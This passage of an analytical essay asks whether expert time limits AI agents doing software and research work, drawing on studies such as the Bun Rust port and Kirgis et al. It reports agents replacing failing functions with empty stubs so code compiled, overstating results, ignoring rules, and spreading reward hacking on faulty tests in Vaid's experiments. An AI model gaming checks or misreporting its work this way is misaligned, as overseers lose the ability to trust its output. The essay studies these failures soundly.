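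Most of the 50-point gap predates the agents. In early 2024, when the analysis found no traces of AI in any pull request, the same group's review rate was already only about 50 percent. Its members may tend to work alone on their own projects. The fall from 50 to under 30 percent is better evidence than the full gap that review suffers when one person produces a great deal.

The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. Weighting by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it.

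### Much more code, somewhat more software

Merged code is still not finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched developers who had started using AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40 percent. The cumulative rise was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

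The gains are smaller at later stages of the process. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, summarises the result as 180 percent more coding activity, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the newest tools, with 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort would be useless without more human effort, while at high values either could replace the other.

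A standard formula from economics shows how strict 0.25 is. If A is the amount of AI effort, H is the amount of human effort and a is a weight between 0 and 1, then

output = [aA⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³]^(−1/3)

Suppose A and H both start at 1, and A rises to 2.8 to represent 180 percent more coding. With a = 0.57, output rises by 30 percent, matching the figure for releases. Raising A without limit would bring the total gain to only about 32 percent, while doubling H with A at 2.8 would raise output by a further 79 percent. H is therefore very close to a true bottleneck in this example, though the example is much simpler than a real software company.

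The formula assumes that human effort is the missing input, but other explanations would produce similar numbers. Some teams release software on a fixed schedule, however much code they write. Agents may also save their work more often than people do, so that commit counts overstate what they accomplish. Similarly, the planners could double the number of entries in a table by halving the step between them.

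Developers may instead have lacked users. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. If people have little use for more apps, another reviewer or product manager would not help. The study is good evidence that writing code was not the main limit on finished software, but weaker evidence that human review or planning was.

### What Bun's old code and tests supplied

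One large programming job needed very little human time. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days while he supervised. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had early access to a strong model and some reason to present it well.

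At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, well above the WPA's 37.5 computers per planner. If all 64 had run day and night for 11 days, they would have worked about 17,000 hours. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day, he had about 28 seconds for each agent-hour. Both figures are guesses, since the agents were not always busy and he does not say how many hours he worked, but he clearly could not have read everything they wrote.

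He spent only about three hours with Claude working out rules for translating Zig patterns into Rust, which became a written guide for the other agents. Another group of agents worked out and wrote down when the program should free each piece of memory, and he read over both documents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The planning was short because the old program already contained most of the plan. A planner on a new project has to decide what each part should do and how the parts fit together, but here an agent could copy the behaviour of the Zig file. Sumner also did not have to think of the next task. The 1,448 files divided the translation into tasks. Once the agents had translated them, the compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors to fix, and after that the failing tests provided the next list.

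Most of the checking came from the tests, which the Bun team had written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they worked equally well on the new version. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million comparisons with known answers. Two more agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

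Much of the human time therefore went into the project before the port. Sumner wrote his first line of Zig in April 2021 and spent a year writing the first version of Bun. Later work on the project produced the code and tests that the agents relied on. The port resembles volumes III and IV of the logarithm table, which needed little planning because volumes I and II already existed.

Sumner still had to notice when the process went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a copy of the code began to interfere with one another's unsaved work. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but did not do what it was supposed to. In both cases he changed the instructions for all the agents, as a planner might correct a worksheet, instead of repairing each result.

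Some mistakes passed every test. The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. In one, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that limit. The tests evidently did not include a project that large, but somebody who understood the program well might have caught the mistake.

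Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, while the agents cost about $165,000. Even if his estimate is off by a factor of three, his own time was not much of a bottleneck. This is one successful case, and few jobs start with a working version to copy. But it suggests that the planner ratio can be very high when the specification and the checks already exist from earlier work.

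### Whether people are holding back AI research

Most of these results concern software, where changes and releases are fairly easy to count. For AI research as a whole, the best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

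METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the idea that limits on people's time already keep AI research from speeding up.

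Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

People can still be the bottleneck when research speeds up. If agents take over half of a researcher's work, research can go much faster even though the researcher's remaining hours still limit its speed. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. People need the least time to tell whether an agent has succeeded at these tasks.

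## Whether the lesson carries over to experts overseeing AI research agents

Research without clear answers is hard to measure, so the case for a coming shortage of experts rests on an argument more than on data:

1. AI research agents will far outnumber the experts who oversee them.
2. Every research project needs some expert hours to specify the question and judge the result.
3. Experts cannot delegate those hours to agents.
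4. So expert time will limit how much trustworthy research the agents produce.

Agents can already write more papers than anyone has time to read, so the argument has to be about trustworthy results, meaning results that somebody has good reason to believe. The claim about the WPA project was likewise about checked tables.

### More agents than experts

The first premise is probably true. OpenAI's researchers still run far fewer agents each than the WPA had computers per planner, but the number of agents per researcher rose quickly during 2026, and Sumner had dozens of agents working on Bun at once.

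Human time might not be the bottleneck if computing power stays scarce. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to Garicano's model of workers who ask experts for help. They assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, which makes human time the binding constraint whenever people and agents work together. They cite the long growth in computing capacity and the speed of AI models in support of this assumption, but their model does not establish it.

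In the model, though, agents can vastly outnumber experts without expert time limiting total output, which is an objection to the whole argument. Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more agents than the experts can support and that the surplus agents work without human help. If each agent can solve 90 percent of the problems it meets, a thousand unsupervised agents still solve about 900 problems out of 1,000.

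However, an agent that fails in this model produces nothing, so the failure is obvious. A research agent that fails will usually hand in a paper anyway. Suppose each agent meets one problem an hour and each request for help takes an expert six minutes. If agents ask only when they are stuck, an expert can support 100 agents that solve 90 percent of their problems, or 1,000 agents that solve 99 percent. But if agents can't tell when they have failed, and checking a result takes as long as answering a request, the expert has to check every result and can support only ten agents, however good they are.

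The number of agents therefore matters less than whether they can detect their own failures. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report from their benchmark tests that leading models have become more accurate but are still poor at detecting whether they have succeeded.

### Judging a table entry and judging a paper

An entry in a mathematical table has one right value, and anyone can check it by computing it another way, without knowing what the table is for. But to judge a research result, someone has to decide whether the experiment tested the question, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the answer is worth having.

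Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents meet this standard. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the resulting papers as if they were reviewing for the conference.

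The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and a good deal of debugging, but they lacked judgment. One was supposed to design a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. After its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

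No check like differencing would have caught this mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and the agents supplied code for reproducing every result. Someone could have rerun all the experiments, reproduced the numbers and still accepted a bad conclusion.

Kirgis and colleagues say that grading also takes days of an expert's time, which is why they studied only two papers. An expert who spent two days on each paper could keep up with at most three agents working at this pace. That limit is far lower than the one the WPA's planners faced, although an expert could have rejected papers as weak as these after a quick look.

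This study calls for caution because it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the rejections were not close, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may well do better, which would weaken the evidence that agents need help, but someone would still have to judge whether their papers were good.

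A numerical target makes the judging easier, because an expert can compare the result with the target instead of spending days evaluating it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. In the published technique, which the agents had never seen, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 percent of its gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

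But the agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. The article's subtitle, answering the question in its title, is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied tended to understate their achievements, dropping their more marketable claims and hedging so heavily that one grader found it hard to tell what they had done. So a reader can't correct for the problem by discounting every agent's claims equally.

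### Research with a number to improve

The best objection to the second premise is that a lot of AI research does have a metric to improve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret its results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs and have to think it through. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research.

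Like a worksheet, a metric can be used many times once an expert has chosen it. Agents can run thousands of experiments against it with almost no further expert time. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much progress at the leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much on steady improvement against metrics. If it depends mostly on steady improvement, each project could need close to zero expert hours.

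Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the main reply in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, even tasks that look clear-cut require judgment. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does. It might also make a mistake that no person would think to look for, such as giving the test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is about.

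A flaw in a metric also affects every experiment that uses it, just as one wrong constant could have spoiled two volumes of logarithms. So a metric reduces the expert hours needed but makes each hour matter more. The second premise holds for open-ended questions and for deciding what a body of results implies, but it is much weaker for the experiments in between.

### Plans that agents write

Even if a project needs hours of judgment, an agent might be able to provide that judgment. Agents can draft plans. Both graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

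The agents did badly once those ideas ran into trouble. One set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose one after five hours. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, usually after small experiments that could not have been conclusive. They then kept adding caveats and robustness checks to the weaker projects that remained, although they had days left and could have started again.

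The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore and exceeded the conference's nine-page limit in both papers. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the setup, and it made broad changes based on single examples. An expert can therefore delegate the first draft of a plan, but probably can't yet delegate the decision to abandon it.

### Checks that agents run

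Checking looks easier to hand over to AI systems. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, people increasingly use them to write code, write its tests and check it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes an automated judge that grades attempts to replicate published papers. The judge writes its own marking scheme, and its grades agree with human assessments.

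This is good evidence against the third premise as a general rule. But a replication has a published paper to match, so the judge starts with a fairly good idea of what success looks like, unlike a judge of new research.

The AI reviews that Kirgis and colleagues arranged were better than one might expect. The agents' own review process never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it was too mild, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the worst problems among many small ones, so the agents gave them no special weight. Because both papers were bad, we can't tell from the experiment whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

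The agents had outside reviewing tools too. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that nobody should trust this tool on its own. An expert might have known to ignore it. Finding out which automated reviewers deserve trust requires comparing them with expert judgments on both good and bad papers, which takes the expert time that these reviewers are supposed to save. However, each reviewer may need this comparison only once, rather than for every paper.

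### Proofs, and the choice of what to prove

The strongest case for delegated checking comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that this suits AI so well because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker needs no judgment, much like a WPA computer taking differences.

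Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported on work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Reading them at one line a second would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Nobody has to read them, so expert review does not limit how many proofs Claude can write.

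But someone had to choose what to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of a computer, the tested parts of these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition a programmer wrote into the code). A program could meet this standard and still return a wrong answer, as long as no assertion ruled that answer out. The checker cannot establish whether the guarantee is worth having or whether the model of the computer is realistic.

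The choice took little time in this case. "It should not crash" is a sensible aim for nearly any program, and OpenNET reports that software converted existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs, into the exact statements to prove. People had set up those tests earlier for other reasons, and Anthropic and Theorem could draw on them much as Sumner drew on Bun's old tests.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used agents to write proofs about CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so the agents copied the program's functions line by line into a proof language and tested the copies against the original. A second agent must accept each function, and has accepted 4,071 so far. The work has led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

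A crash is obviously a fault, but if a function does something odd without crashing, a proof can only establish that it does so. Somebody still has to decide whether it should. Formal verification therefore removes nearly all of the review time and leaves part of the planning time, as Blanch's methods did for tables. Most research questions are harder to turn into provable statements than questions about Python code are.

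### Why more checkers may not help

A company can make up for an unreliable AI reviewer by adding more reviewers only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, three reviewers will all miss the same error only once in 1,000 times. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the three will all miss about 5 percent of errors, 50 times as many, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help.

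Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more blind spots with one another than people do, because many agents have the same underlying model and similar training. Human approval may not reveal these blind spots, because if a company trains agents to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone did so anyway. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that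 saw only honest work.

One experiment added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Rejecting bad work therefore didn't stop it from making the next round of work worse. At the WPA, by contrast, a human computer who saw someone else's wrong sum had no reason to copy it.

Some results suggest the problem can be reduced. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning from an honest agent, and only 2 after a second. Using a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but a new agent given only their notes cheated little more than usual.

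Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so nobody knows how common this is in real research teams. Even so, the result is a good reason not to count reports from agents that read the same record as independent evidence. Someone has to plan which agents see what, though one decision can cover thousands of agents.

### Whether expert time is the limit

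The third premise is partly true. Experts can delegate much of the checking and some of the planning, but they still have to choose the aims and find out which checks to trust. The time this takes will not necessarily delay research.

Carlsmith gives one reason why experts might not be a bottleneck. Agents could continue their research without waiting for experts, while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. This maintains the amount of research, but not necessarily the amount that anyone has checked. If the experts fall a year behind, the agents will have spent that year building on results that may be wrong.

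He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People often trust a textbook because they trust its authors, without checking every claim. Experts could similarly test an agent on problems they know how to judge, then trust it with others. If the testing takes 1,000 expert hours and the agent goes on to complete 10,000 projects, that comes to six minutes of expert time per project. This is the most promising way around the bottleneck, because the expert time needed doesn't grow with the number of projects.

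Whether the lesson applies to experts overseeing AI research agents depends on whether good work on the test problems predicts good work on the real ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly for tasks that people judge poorly. Companies also replace their models often. If a new model arrives after 100 projects and the testing has to start again, the time required rises to ten hours per project.

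The evidence has a more basic gap. Expert time is the bottleneck only if more of it would raise output, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Money for running the model was evidently not the limit in the two main runs, since both agents left more than half of it unspent. But the agents had almost no expert guidance between receiving the question and submitting the paper. An hour with one of the original authors on the second day might have rescued the project. Or the agents might have responded by adding caveats, as they did with the AI reviewers, in which case the limit was their own ability. Running the experiment with and without that hour would be a cheap way to find out.

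The argument is most convincing where people cannot safely learn from mistakes. If an agent's idea for a faster training method is wrong, the next training run fails and somebody tries again. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about research on whether a new model is safe to release, where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. They imagine ten papers that all suggest a model is safe and all rest on the same untested assumption. Each paper may be sound when judged alone, but for now it takes an expert to notice that together they provide little more evidence than one.

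### Workers who choose their own steps

The biggest difference is that the WPA project's human computers followed fixed steps, while AI research agents choose their own. A planner knew every operation on a worksheet, so she could work out beforehand what a correct column should look like and how large a deviation to allow. An expert who gives an agent a research question doesn't know which experiments it will run, so can't prepare a check for each one.

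A human computer also could not change the task. An adder who met a sum with mixed colours passed it on, while the agent that failed to build a detector changed the question. An agent needs a lot of skill to recognise that a research project is not working, and no one has written a rule for this as simple as the one on the WPA's wall.

This freedom also saves experts a great deal of time. When four rented machines kept crashing during one of the runs, the agent traced the crashes to a missing folder and carried on. A WPA computer with a faulty worksheet would have had to wait for a planner. In their model, Ide and Talamàs assume that experts can't write their knowledge down in advance as a plan. If that is true of research, nobody could run it from worksheets, and only workers who can choose their own steps would be useful.

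Finally, Blanch could do everything that her computers could do, and usually better. Experts don't always have this advantage over AI agents. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models knowledge as having more than one dimension, so that a person and an AI can each solve problems that the other cannot. An expert may therefore have to judge work that relies on mathematics or programming they don't know well. The WPA never faced this problem, and hiring more experts would solve it only if the new ones knew things the current ones don't.
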